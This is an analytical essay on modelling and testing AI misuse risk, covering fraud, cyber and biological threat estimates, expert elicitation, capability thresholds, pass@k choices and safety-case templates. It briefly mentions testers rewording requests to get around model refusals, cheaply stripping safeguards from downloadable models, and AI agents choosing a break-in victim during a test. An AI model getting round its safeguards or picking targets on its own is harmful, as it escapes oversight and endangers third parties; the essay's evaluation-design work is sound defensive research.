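A Bayesian network can express this kind of link. Suppose half of all firms phone the supplier before they pay a new bill. A fake succeeds 2% of the time at those firms and 38% of the time at the others, so the average is still 20%. Perfect wording might raise the success rate to 100% at the firms that don't phone, but the rate would stay at 2% at the firms that do. The average then rises to 51%, so better wording can multiply the loss by at most 2.55. The simple formula gave a limit of 5 because it treated all recipients alike.

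A simulation addresses a different weakness, that nobody knows the five numbers exactly. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the loss runs from roughly $0.8 million to $5 million. If an analyst who overrates one quantity tends to overrate them all, the errors compound, and in the extreme case the range runs from about $0.26 million to $15 million. Whether experts' errors are correlated can therefore matter more than how large each error is.

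### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The most detailed public example of this approach is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a 2025 report led by SaferAI. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, which the researchers chose by combining types of actor, target and attack. They first used crime statistics, case studies and reviews by specialists to estimate each scenario's yearly losses if AI gave attackers no real help.

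They took the steps from the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, keeping only those whose failure would end the attack. They rejected attack trees of specific computer networks because no single network is typical, data on particular networks are sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

They then linked AI ability to risk through two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts looked at a test task, assumed an AI could solve tasks up to that difficulty, and estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that each step would succeed. For ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert had to give 50 such estimates, with a range and reasons for each. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In what is known as a Delphi study, the experts answered separately, discussed their answers in a workshop, and answered again.

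The nine people worked only on the ransomware scenario. For the others, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. When the model also estimated the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more. The finding that AI raises risk in seven of nine scenarios therefore depends mostly on estimates from a language model that tended to give lower figures than people did.

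For the AI of late 2025, the largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. Neither test measures the ability to manipulate people, which the report acknowledges as a limitation, so the largest proportional increase appears where the tests are least closely linked to the risk.

Risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware against large firms, partly because of the method. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline. The baseline ranges included a few very high values that raised the average, so the narrower ranges lowered it even where the most likely value had hardly changed.

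Each run of the simulation drew all its values from one expert, so an expert who was pessimistic about everything would stay pessimistic throughout the run. This keeps the disagreement between experts visible. The range of possible losses widened as the assumed AI ability rose, and no single factor explained most of the uncertainty. However, the test scores go out of date quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the best Cybench result at about 93% by mid-2026, so Cybench can hardly distinguish between the newest models.

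### Estimates for biological attacks

An analyst can compare a cyber model with next year's crime figures but has almost nothing to check a model of biological terrorism against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that none of the formula's three parts has a usable record: attempts are close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate for the whole pathway, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. In an account of an expert discussion, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set a credible baseline or measure uplift.

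In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI policy research centre, tries to estimate risk from test results. His simple model combines historical cases, expert estimates and reference classes, which are groups of similar events whose frequency is known. The main result starts with AI raising by 10 percentage points the share of science undergraduates who have a particular ability. This is a useful starting point because a trial can measure it.

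Suppose, using invented numbers, that one science graduate a year attempts an attack, 5% of graduates have the necessary skill, and a skilled person has a 2% chance of completing everything else. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then 0.1%. If AI raises the share with the skill to 15%, the chance rises to 0.3%. If only one graduate every ten years makes an attempt, both chances fall tenfold, but AI still triples the risk. A trial can measure the change in the share with the skill, which determines the proportional increase in risk. The size of the risk also depends on how many people try, which nobody knows.

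By a standard calculation, the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues are consistent with a gain of at most about 7 percentage points in the share of people who complete the core tasks. A rise of 10 points would be more than the trial supports for beginners using mid-2025 models, though its tasks may not match the ability Righetti had in mind.

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the final risk directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy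 of safeguards*.

The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. If language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, the figure rose to 1.5%. Multiplying these probabilities by the minimum of 100,000 deaths gives at least 300 expected deaths a year at baseline and at least 1,500 with those abilities.

A conditional forecast is useful because readers can check whether the condition has come true. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives scores of about 52% for the best models and 22% for experts on one virology troubleshooting test, so at least part of the condition no longer looks hypothetical. The 1.5% could still be wrong. It is a judgement about a whole pathway, and readers who disagree with it can't tell from the figure alone whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their skill or the spread of the disease.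 Righetti also took part in the survey, so the survey is not independent support for his model.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters to predict the result of the laboratory trial. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions, did better than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together. This agreement is encouraging, but people who have read the same evidence and one another's forecasts can also agree on a wrong answer.

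Forecasters also predicted that the outbreak risk would double if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Under the basic formula, a fivefold rise in participants' success would multiply the risk by five if every attacker were like them and nothing else changed. A doubling would fit if such people accounted for a quarter of the baseline risk, because the other three quarters would stay the same (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). Alternatively, forecasters may have expected other steps to stop most beginners who had the laboratory skill.

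### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

The same formula could help set common rules for companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, from July 2026, translates developers' differently worded capability thresholds into additional harm per year. It adds a factor for exposure, which depends on how the model is released. Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface, lower when the company vets its customers, and sometimes higher when people can download the weights.

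For cybercrime, one numerical model starts from an estimate that attacks cost the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this among ten kinds of attack. For example, 80 million attempts to phish for passwords, with a 10% success rate and $10,000 in harm per success, come to $80 billion. It then assumes that AI increases the number of attempts and, for less sophisticated attackers, the success rate. On these assumptions, releasing an AI model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the public would add $67.9 billion in harm a year, of which $49.65 billion would come from the simplest crimes.

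The paper presents these as its own illustrative assumptions. It fits the figures for the ten attacks to a total of $500 billion, so the large share for phishing is a choice rather than a finding. The total also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Comparing it with California's $1 billion threshold for a single incident requires care, because the model adds up a year of mostly small attacks.

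The paper's proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget and number of trials. Earlier models never completed it, while GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering it. This requirement has no effect, because the chosen interval's lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. If the lower end had to exceed 1%, for example, a model would need at least two successes in ten attempts to trigger the rule.

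For biology, the paper sets out six stages and deliberately does not produce a number. It recommends measuring uplift at the stages that still hold most people back. It warns that listing only one route for a stage understates the risk. If an actor has two independent routes with success rates of 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 28%. For AI that automates AI research, the paper judges that modelling the pathways to harm isn't currently feasible and proposes monitoring the speed of AI progress instead.

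### Scenarios without probabilities

Researchers also continue to write threat models as stories and diagrams. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines mistakes by AI developers, companies that distribute models, and governments, and includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

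In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper defines a major event by the same size of harm as California's law. He expects such an attack would probably involve either a model with downloadable weights or a closed model with poor safeguards. He reasons that a company can protect a closed model with many layers of safeguards, whereas someone can remove the safeguards of a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars at most.

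The predictions make the pre-mortem more useful than an ordinary story because readers can check them against events. But the prediction about models would be wrong only if a major attack used a well-protected closed model. After a successful attack, people would probably conclude that the safeguards had been poor, so the prediction could hardly fail. Casper's expectation that downloadable models would match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 is easier to check because it has a date. In the interview he attached no probabilities to his forecasts and described the risk of a major attack as credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

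Ze Shen Chin's 2025 paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses diagrams to describe six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control over AI; gradual loss of control over AI; environmental damage; and conflict between states. For each risk, it gives the three-part pathway described earlier, a flowchart of one example, and a historical comparison. The biological diagram shows where people could intervene, from limiting what a design tool can do to making an epidemic less severe.

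The method is less helpful for the other risks. For conflict between states, the event that sets off the harm "could be triggered by any event", so an analyst doesn't know what to look for. The diagram for a sudden loss of control adapts a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones. For gradual loss of control, the comparison is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US shares, though prices recovered within half an hour. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can interact badly, but people did not lose control of society. Chin acknowledges that the diagrams show only one scenario per risk and give no probabilities or severities.

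### Arguments for and against numbers

The strongest objection to numerical models is false precision. A figure of $67.9 billion looks exact, even though it relies on an estimate of total cybercrime that could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction and two in the other. Readers may repeat the number without the caveats, and a company may quote whichever figure makes its AI model look safe.

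Data are also scarce, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks that succeed. Where data are missing, analysts turn to experts, who disagree. In SaferAI's Delphi study, one expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average didn't reliably express more uncertainty. On a scale where 1 means that uncertainty rises perfectly in line with distance from the average, the experts scored 0.38 on average, and the lowest scored 0.08.

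Splitting a pathway into steps can also mislead. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each give an overall chance of 11%. But someone who has completed the first five has shown skill, so the probabilities of the later steps should probably be higher. If all ten probabilities were 0.95, the overall chance would be 60%. An analyst who forgets that early success makes later success more likely can make almost any threat look negligible by splitting it into enough steps.

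Details make a written scenario more believable, but each added detail makes it less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. Readers who remember a vivid scenario may spend money on defences against that exact sequence and neglect a duller threat that is far more common.

Written scenarios also rely on unstated numerical estimates. A company that calls a risk "low" has made some judgement about how many people will try and how often they will succeed, but outsiders can't check it. Two experts who disagree over whether a risk is "low" may have the same probability in mind, or figures a hundred times apart. SaferAI argues that published estimates let experts find exactly where they disagree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* notes that the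 US nuclear regulator also uses structured expert judgement, so relying on experts doesn't by itself discredit a model. However, nuclear engineers can also check their estimates against failure records.

The arguments for numbers seem stronger for common crimes, where errors eventually show up in the statistics. For biological attacks, a conditional forecast or an estimated ratio is easier to defend than a yearly number of deaths. For AI systems that act on their own, most of the evidence comes from a few recent incidents, and analysts can probably justify no more than verbal labels with stated reasons. In an Alignment Forum post, Jan and Charbel (2025) argue that most AI risk models are open to harsh criticism and that many widely discussed risks have no rigorous model at all. They see this as a reason to build more models, so that critics have something specific to improve.

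### What sensitivity analysis can settle

In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes the inputs within their plausible ranges and checks whether the conclusion changes. Often it doesn't, because a decision may not depend on the most uncertain numbers.

Suppose a bank can pay for only one defence against fake invoices. A campaign encouraging firms to phone their suppliers would cut the probability that a firm believes and pays a fake invoice from 0.2 to 0.1, halving the loss. Faster recalls would cut the probability that the thieves manage to move the money from 0.4 to 0.3, reducing the loss by a quarter. The campaign is the better choice however many invoices the thieves send and whatever each is worth, because those quantities change both losses by the same factor.

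Deciding whether to pay for the campaign requires only a rough estimate of the number of invoices. If the campaign costs $800,000 a year, it pays for itself when the yearly loss is above $1.6 million. With the other numbers unchanged, that means more than 800 invoices. An analyst who is confident that the true figure is between 900 and 3,000 doesn't need a narrower range.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the same approach to its own results. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year instead of $500 billion, the added harm from a public release falls to about $13.6 billion, still well above the $1 billion reference. If defenders' AI cancelled all the extra harm from the simplest crimes, $18.25 billion would remain. Even with both changes, the figure would be about $3.7 billion. The conclusion about a release to vetted customers is much less secure. The central estimate of its harm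 is below the reference, but that estimate depends on invented figures for how well vetting and monitoring work. Measuring those safeguards would therefore help the decision more than refining the estimate of global cybercrime.

Sensitivity analysis tests only the inputs that someone varies. The $3.7 billion estimate still relies on assumptions about how much AI helps more sophisticated attackers, and if those were nearly four times too high, the figure would drop below $1 billion. If all the experts share a mistaken belief, their ranges may not include the true value.

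The method also can't reveal a pathway that the model leaves out. All nine SaferAI scenarios begin with people who choose to attack someone, so changing the numbers would not have made them cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents chose the victim during a test. A written scenario about agents trying to find out how their work is scored could have described it, even without probabilities.

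## How specific must a threat model be before it can guide a test?

A threat model is specific enough to guide a test when it settles the choices a tester has to make, or narrows them so far that the remaining options would all lead to the same verdict. A single sentence about AI agents trying to learn how their work is scored isn't enough, because a tester would also need to know how many agents to run, for how long, with which tools, and which result should cause alarm.

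### Which entry settles which choice

The table uses the three people who send fake invoices as its example.

| Entry in the threat model | Choice it settles | For the fake invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's skill and numbers | Who takes part, and whether they work alone | Groups of three with everyday chatbot skills |
| Actor's money and equipment | Tools, computing budget and number of tries | Under $1,000, laptops and a public chatbot |
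| Actor's time | Length of the test | Up to a month, or a smaller task in less time |
| Step | The task | Write an invoice that a bookkeeper will pay |
| Target and defences | Conditions around the task | Bookkeepers who can phone the supplier |
| Baseline | The control group | Groups with a copied template and a search engine |
| Size of harm | The pass mark | The highest payment rate that keeps losses acceptable |

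The description of the actor determines the most choices in designing a test. Zhang proposes that testers match their elicitation, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance, to what the actor could manage. To represent someone who only types into a chatbot, testers might reword requests to get around its refusals. They would also train the model further if the actor could change its weights. Zhang suggests giving the model hints that supply what the actor already knows. The microbiology graduate described earlier needs no help with basic methods, so a test that ends when the model gets one wrong would underrate the model's usefulness to that person.

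An attacker's time is harder to reproduce in a test. NIST advises testers who compress weeks of work into a few hours to shrink the task as well. Zhang points out that participants spend the start of any session getting used to the set-up, so a one-day test can underestimate a model if the real attacker has six months. NIST also recommends measuring participants' skill with a short test on the first day, because people judge their own ability badly.

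The baseline has to specify whether the control group gets only a search engine or last year's chatbot as well, because the measured uplift will usually be smaller if the group has the chatbot.

### Five tries or a hundred?

Zhang asks about pass@5 and pass@100, which count a task as solved if at least one of 5 or 100 tries succeeds, respectively. The choice between them can change the verdict on a model. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent try, its pass@5 is about 10% and its pass@100 is about 87%. A developer that treats 50% as alarming would clear the model on pass@5 but hold it back on pass@100.

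The actor's budget gives a better number than either. If a try costs $20 in computing and has a 2% chance of working, a person with $1,000 can afford 50 tries, and the chance that at least one works is about 64%. This assumes that the actor can tell which try worked and that failed tries do the actor no harm. Those assumptions hold for an attack on a private copy of a program but not for one on a closely watched network. A beginner with a hundred different sets of laboratory advice can't carry them all out or pick the correct one, so the most useful measure for that actor is probably how often the first answer is right.

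Testers can reduce their dependence on this choice by reporting the success rate for a single try and the number of tries they made. Readers can then calculate the chance that a richer or poorer actor would succeed. This calculation can overstate the risk, since a model that misunderstands a task may fail the same way on every try. It can also understate the risk, because a model that fails all of 100 tries could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and an actor with 200 tries would then almost certainly succeed.

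### Two teams, one threat model

Developers could check whether a threat model is specific enough by giving it to two teams that don't talk to each other. Each team would write a one-page test plan covering participants, tools, time, number of tries, task, control group and pass mark. If the plans differ in a way that could change the test's conclusion, the difference shows which entry in the threat model is missing or vague. This check takes a few days, whereas a trial with people can take months.

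The teams are likely to disagree. Zhang cites research on six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social conduct. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and 38% of the divergence arose because the agencies assessed different things.

The label "low-skilled actor", which Zhang found in Microsoft's policy on cyberattacks, would probably fail the check on its own. One team might recruit office workers and give them an afternoon with an ordinary chatbot, while the other might recruit first-year computing students and give them two weeks, free hacking tools and a model without safeguards. If 1% of the office workers and 30% of the students broke into a practice network, the company could truthfully report either figure as the result for low-skilled actors.

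Magic's 2024 policy, which describes the undergraduate attacker mentioned earlier, does much better.

| Choice | "Low-skilled actor" | Magic's 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Open | Strong computer science undergraduates |
| Time | Open | Three months, or a task cut down to fit |
| Computing budget | Open | $1 million, about $11,000 a day |
| Task | Open | An attack on critical infrastructure, of an unstated kind |
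| Control group | Open | Open |
| Pass mark | Open | A "substantial chance" |

Two teams working from Magic's description would probably both build automated agents, because asking a few questions in a chat window would cost far less than $11,000 a day. But one team might attack a copy of a hospital's booking system and the other a copy of a power company's control network. One might take "substantial" to mean 10% and the other 50%. They could therefore reach opposite verdicts despite agreeing about the actor. To prevent this, Magic would need to specify the type of target and its defences, what the student could do without the model, and a number for the chance of success.

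Agreement between the teams shows that the text is clear, but not that the scenario is likely or important. Two teams from the same company may also agree because they share habits that aren't written in the text, so at least one team should come from outside the company.

### A pass mark for the fake invoices

If a threat model includes numbers, testers can work out a pass mark from the amount of harm considered acceptable. In the invoice example, the yearly loss is $10 million multiplied by the share of recipients who believe the invoice and pay, which is 0.2 without AI. If a regulator decides that the loss must stay under $4 million a year, and the number of invoices doesn't change, the share must stay below 0.4. The test therefore has to check whether the AI model raises the share to 0.4 or more. The $4 million limit is a judgement about acceptable harm, and no test can determine it.

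This pass mark is an uplift ratio of 2. A tester who instead used Vaccaro and colleagues' example ratio of 5 would raise the alarm only when every recipient pays and firms lose $10 million.

The pass mark also determines the size of the trial. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 with that reliability takes about 130 recipients in each group. A trial with 25 in each group would detect it only about a third of the time. To show that the share is below 0.4, a developer should also allow for sampling error. With 400 recipients, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval stays below 0.4 only if no more than about 140 (35%) pay.

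The mark is valid only if the recipients resemble the real targets. In the version of the example where half of all firms phone the supplier, fakes succeed 2% of the time at those firms and 38% at the others. Testers who recruited only firms that don't phone would measure a 38% success rate without AI, and almost any increase with AI would seem to break the limit. The right mark for those firms alone is 78%, because the average of 2% and 78% is 40%.

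The assumption about the number of invoices matters just as much. If the AI model lets the thieves send 2,000 invoices a year instead of 1,000, the share of people who pay must stay below 0.2, and it is already 0.2. The model would then break the limit even if the invoices were no more convincing. Testers should therefore count how many invoices each group can produce, as well as how many people pay.

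### From an actor to a proxy task

Few threat models have numbers this convenient. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to design a test without an estimate of harm. They wrote the template at GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute for developers who want to argue that a model can't seriously increase cyber risk because it lacks the ability, even with no safeguards. It takes the form of a safety case, a method that, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. The developer works through these steps:

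1. Separate familiar kinds of cyberattack, which it can test for, from new kinds, which it has to watch for after release.
2. Describe the familiar attacks as combinations of a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
3. Choose proxy tasks. The example uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system. One set covers finding flaws and the other exploiting them.
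4. Establish how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks without the model.
5. Decide whether to test people using a chatbot, the model working as an agent, or an agent with some human help.
6. Run the tests and give evidence that they drew out the model's full ability.

The model passes if it doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of the next actor up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues defined this threshold in words because they thought evaluators could not yet reliably assess AI risk against a numerical one. Under this rule, a model can pass even if it helps non-experts substantially. If non-experts solve 5% of the challenges unaided and apprentices solve 30%, a model that lifts non-experts to 25% would pass, although it makes them five times as successful. The rule also ignores extra attempts, and the researchers call for a broader framework that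 covers larger and more frequent attacks.

Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the "easiest" scenarios, which require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it assumes that tasks people find easy are also easy for AI. A model that makes mistakes in simple commands might still be good at finding flaws in code.

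The template also includes "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. For example, evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly, governments may have private data to train it on, and secrecy may hide some methods of attack. Listing these helps a critic find the weak points. The template's claims are either true or false, with no probabilities attached, which can hide how quickly doubt builds up. If an argument needs seven independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the argument has about a 70% chance of holding.

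Developers of the strongest models can no longer rely on the argument from inability. OpenAI can't claim that Astra is too weak to matter, because the model has crossed the company's Critical cyber threshold. Developers can still use the steps from actor to task to test a model's safeguards instead of its abilities, or to assess a smaller model.

### Choosing the kind of task

Two teams could agree on the actor and the step and still choose different kinds of task. Appendix C of NIST's draft guidance describes measurement tasks by five features. The last column matches each feature to the threat model entry that most determines it.

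| Feature | Options | Entry that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Questions, questions with tools, a computer system, conversation with people, physical work, or a simulation | Step |
| Grading | A known answer, an expert with a scoring guide, or an effect on the environment | What counts as completing the step |
| The model's part | Working alone, or helping a person | AI's marginal role |
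| Conclusion | Absolute performance, or performance relative to another model or to people | Baseline and pass mark |
| Closeness to the harmful task | Nearly the same task, a safe proxy, one step of it, a task that needs similar abilities, or a simpler task | How dangerous the real step is |

For the invoices, an expert could grade the wording with a scoring guide, but only payment by a bookkeeper would show that the step had succeeded. Expert grading is cheaper, and NIST accepts cheap tests as a first stage. The developer can stop there if the results suggest the model lacks a dangerous ability, but should move on to more precise and expensive tests if the results are unclear or worrying.

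If a model fails a proxy task that is clearly simpler than the harmful one, it probably can't do the harmful one either, but testers learn little if it succeeds. For the same reason, when NIST gives proxy tasks to people who attack a model's safeguards, it wants those tasks to be at least as easy as the real outcome. NIST notes that in biology and chemistry the simplest tasks are often no longer much use, because leading models already match human experts on them.

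Testers also need evidence that success on the proxy predicts success on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as complexity, expertise, tools and reversibility, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, at which the proxy explains only about 6% of the variation in results on the real task. This seems too weak to support a decision about releasing a model. Their procedure also requires measuring uplift on the harmful task itself, which nobody can safely do for a biological weapon. Testers could check the method on pairs of harmless tasks, but they would still have to assume that it holds for the dangerous one.

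### Less detail for an early test, more for a later one

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse into three stages, and a tester needs more detail for the second than for the first.

A **plausibility** test checks whether an AI system can do a task at all, even once. The tester needs to know what the task is and what would count as doing it. For example, an hour with a chatbot would show that it can write a believable invoice. People who think like attackers usually do this testing before release, and other AI systems can help them.

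**Performance** is how well X does Y, including quality, reliability, cost and improvement over other methods. At this stage the threat model has to specify the actor, the baseline and the budget, because whether a method is cheap depends on who is using it, and whether it is better depends on what it is compared with.

**Observed use** is whether people do Y with X in practice. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring of their users, investigations by journalists and researchers, and incident databases. It mostly helps to correct the threat model, for instance by showing that thieves send the invoices by text message. Careful criminals leave fewer traces, so finding no cases is weak reassurance.

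A short, fairly vague threat model is therefore enough to start testing, as long as testers treat success as a reason to look further. Failure is harder to interpret, because testers can't easily know that they have tried everything. Goldstein and Sastry mention a paper in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. They suggest a safety margin, under which a model that comes close to doing Y counts as able to do it, since later tools or training may enable it to.

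### What vague threat models cost

If threat models don't settle how tests are designed, each group of testers will make its own choices and the results will be hard to compare. The published experiments fit this pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review lists only nine public experiments on whether language models help people with harmful tasks, eight of them from AI developers. Four of the nine don't report how many people took part, and only one has published its data. The review doesn't include the two larger trials with novices from early 2026.

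Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. A later Anthropic experiment on the same type of task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model, which was not statistically significant. The difference might come from chance or from changes in participants, time limits or scoring. The review found no sample size for either experiment, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

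A vague threat model may also lead to an inconclusive verdict. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs". Two teams would struggle to design similar tests from that phrase, and neither could recruit a state weapons programme for a trial. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

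The two verdicts are weaker evidence against vague threat models than they first appear. OpenAI's threshold describes in some detail what the model must be able to do, and within a month the company concluded that Astra had reached it. The earlier doubt probably arose mostly because the model was very capable and testers had not finished examining it. The complaint about vagueness fits Anthropic's case better, but a precise description of the state programme would not have removed the shortage of realistic tests.

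David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right about safety in general, but a developer with a specific threat model can show something narrower, such as that a given group's success rate is very probably below a stated limit. "Cannot rule out" then means that the rate might be above that limit, and more testing can reduce the uncertainty.

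### When detail misleads

A test built around one detailed scenario can miss threats that differ only slightly from it. For example, a developer that studies groups of three with a month and $1,000 will learn little about one person whose software sends 100,000 invoices without supervision. The developer may also train its model to refuse the exact requests in the scenario, then wrongly conclude that the model is safe in general.

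Testing every variation is impractical, since even four actors, three targets and three steps make 36 tests. Zhang's scheme lets an analyst give a range, such as any period up to a month, and testers can then choose the point in the range where the model is likely to help most. They can also change one entry at a time to see which entries affect the result, and withhold one scenario from the people who build the safeguards.

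Publication also limits how specific a threat model can be, because the details testers need most can also help an attacker. A developer could publish the actors, baseline and pass mark, while keeping the exact tasks private and sharing the steps and bottlenecks only with vetted evaluators. Those evaluators could also serve as the outside team in the two-team check. Keeping the tasks private also protects the test, because a model that saw them during training may remember the answers. NIST advises developers to avoid overlap between training and test data and to measure any that remains.

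### A minimum list

The version of a threat model that testers use can be short. Motive needs only a line, because an experiment can't reproduce it. Goemans and colleagues note that participants may lack the determination of real attackers, and testers can only partly make up for this with payment and deadlines. These items seem to be the least that would let two teams design similar tests:

1. **One actor, with qualifications, headcount, money and days.** "Low-skilled" lets testers choose participants who will give them the answer they expect.
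2. **The model version, its safeguards, and whether the actor can change it.** Otherwise testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.
3. **One step, with a result that an observer could check, and the reason for choosing it.** Testers who have to choose for themselves will tend to pick whatever is easiest to score.
4. **The defences around that step.** An undefended target makes almost any attacker look capable.
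5. **A dated baseline.** A fixed date prevents the risk creep described earlier.
6. **The number of tries, and what a failure costs.** This decides between measures such as pass@5 and pass@100.
7. **The largest acceptable harm, and the pass mark that follows from it.** People who set the mark after seeing the results can always find one that the model passes.
8. **What the developer will do if the result is unclear.** "Cannot rule out" is a common outcome, and a company under pressure to release a model will be tempted to treat it as a pass.
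9. **The events that would make the threat model out of date.** A better model, a cheaper tool or a new kind of attack can move the bottleneck, and the old test would then measure a step that no longer stops anyone.
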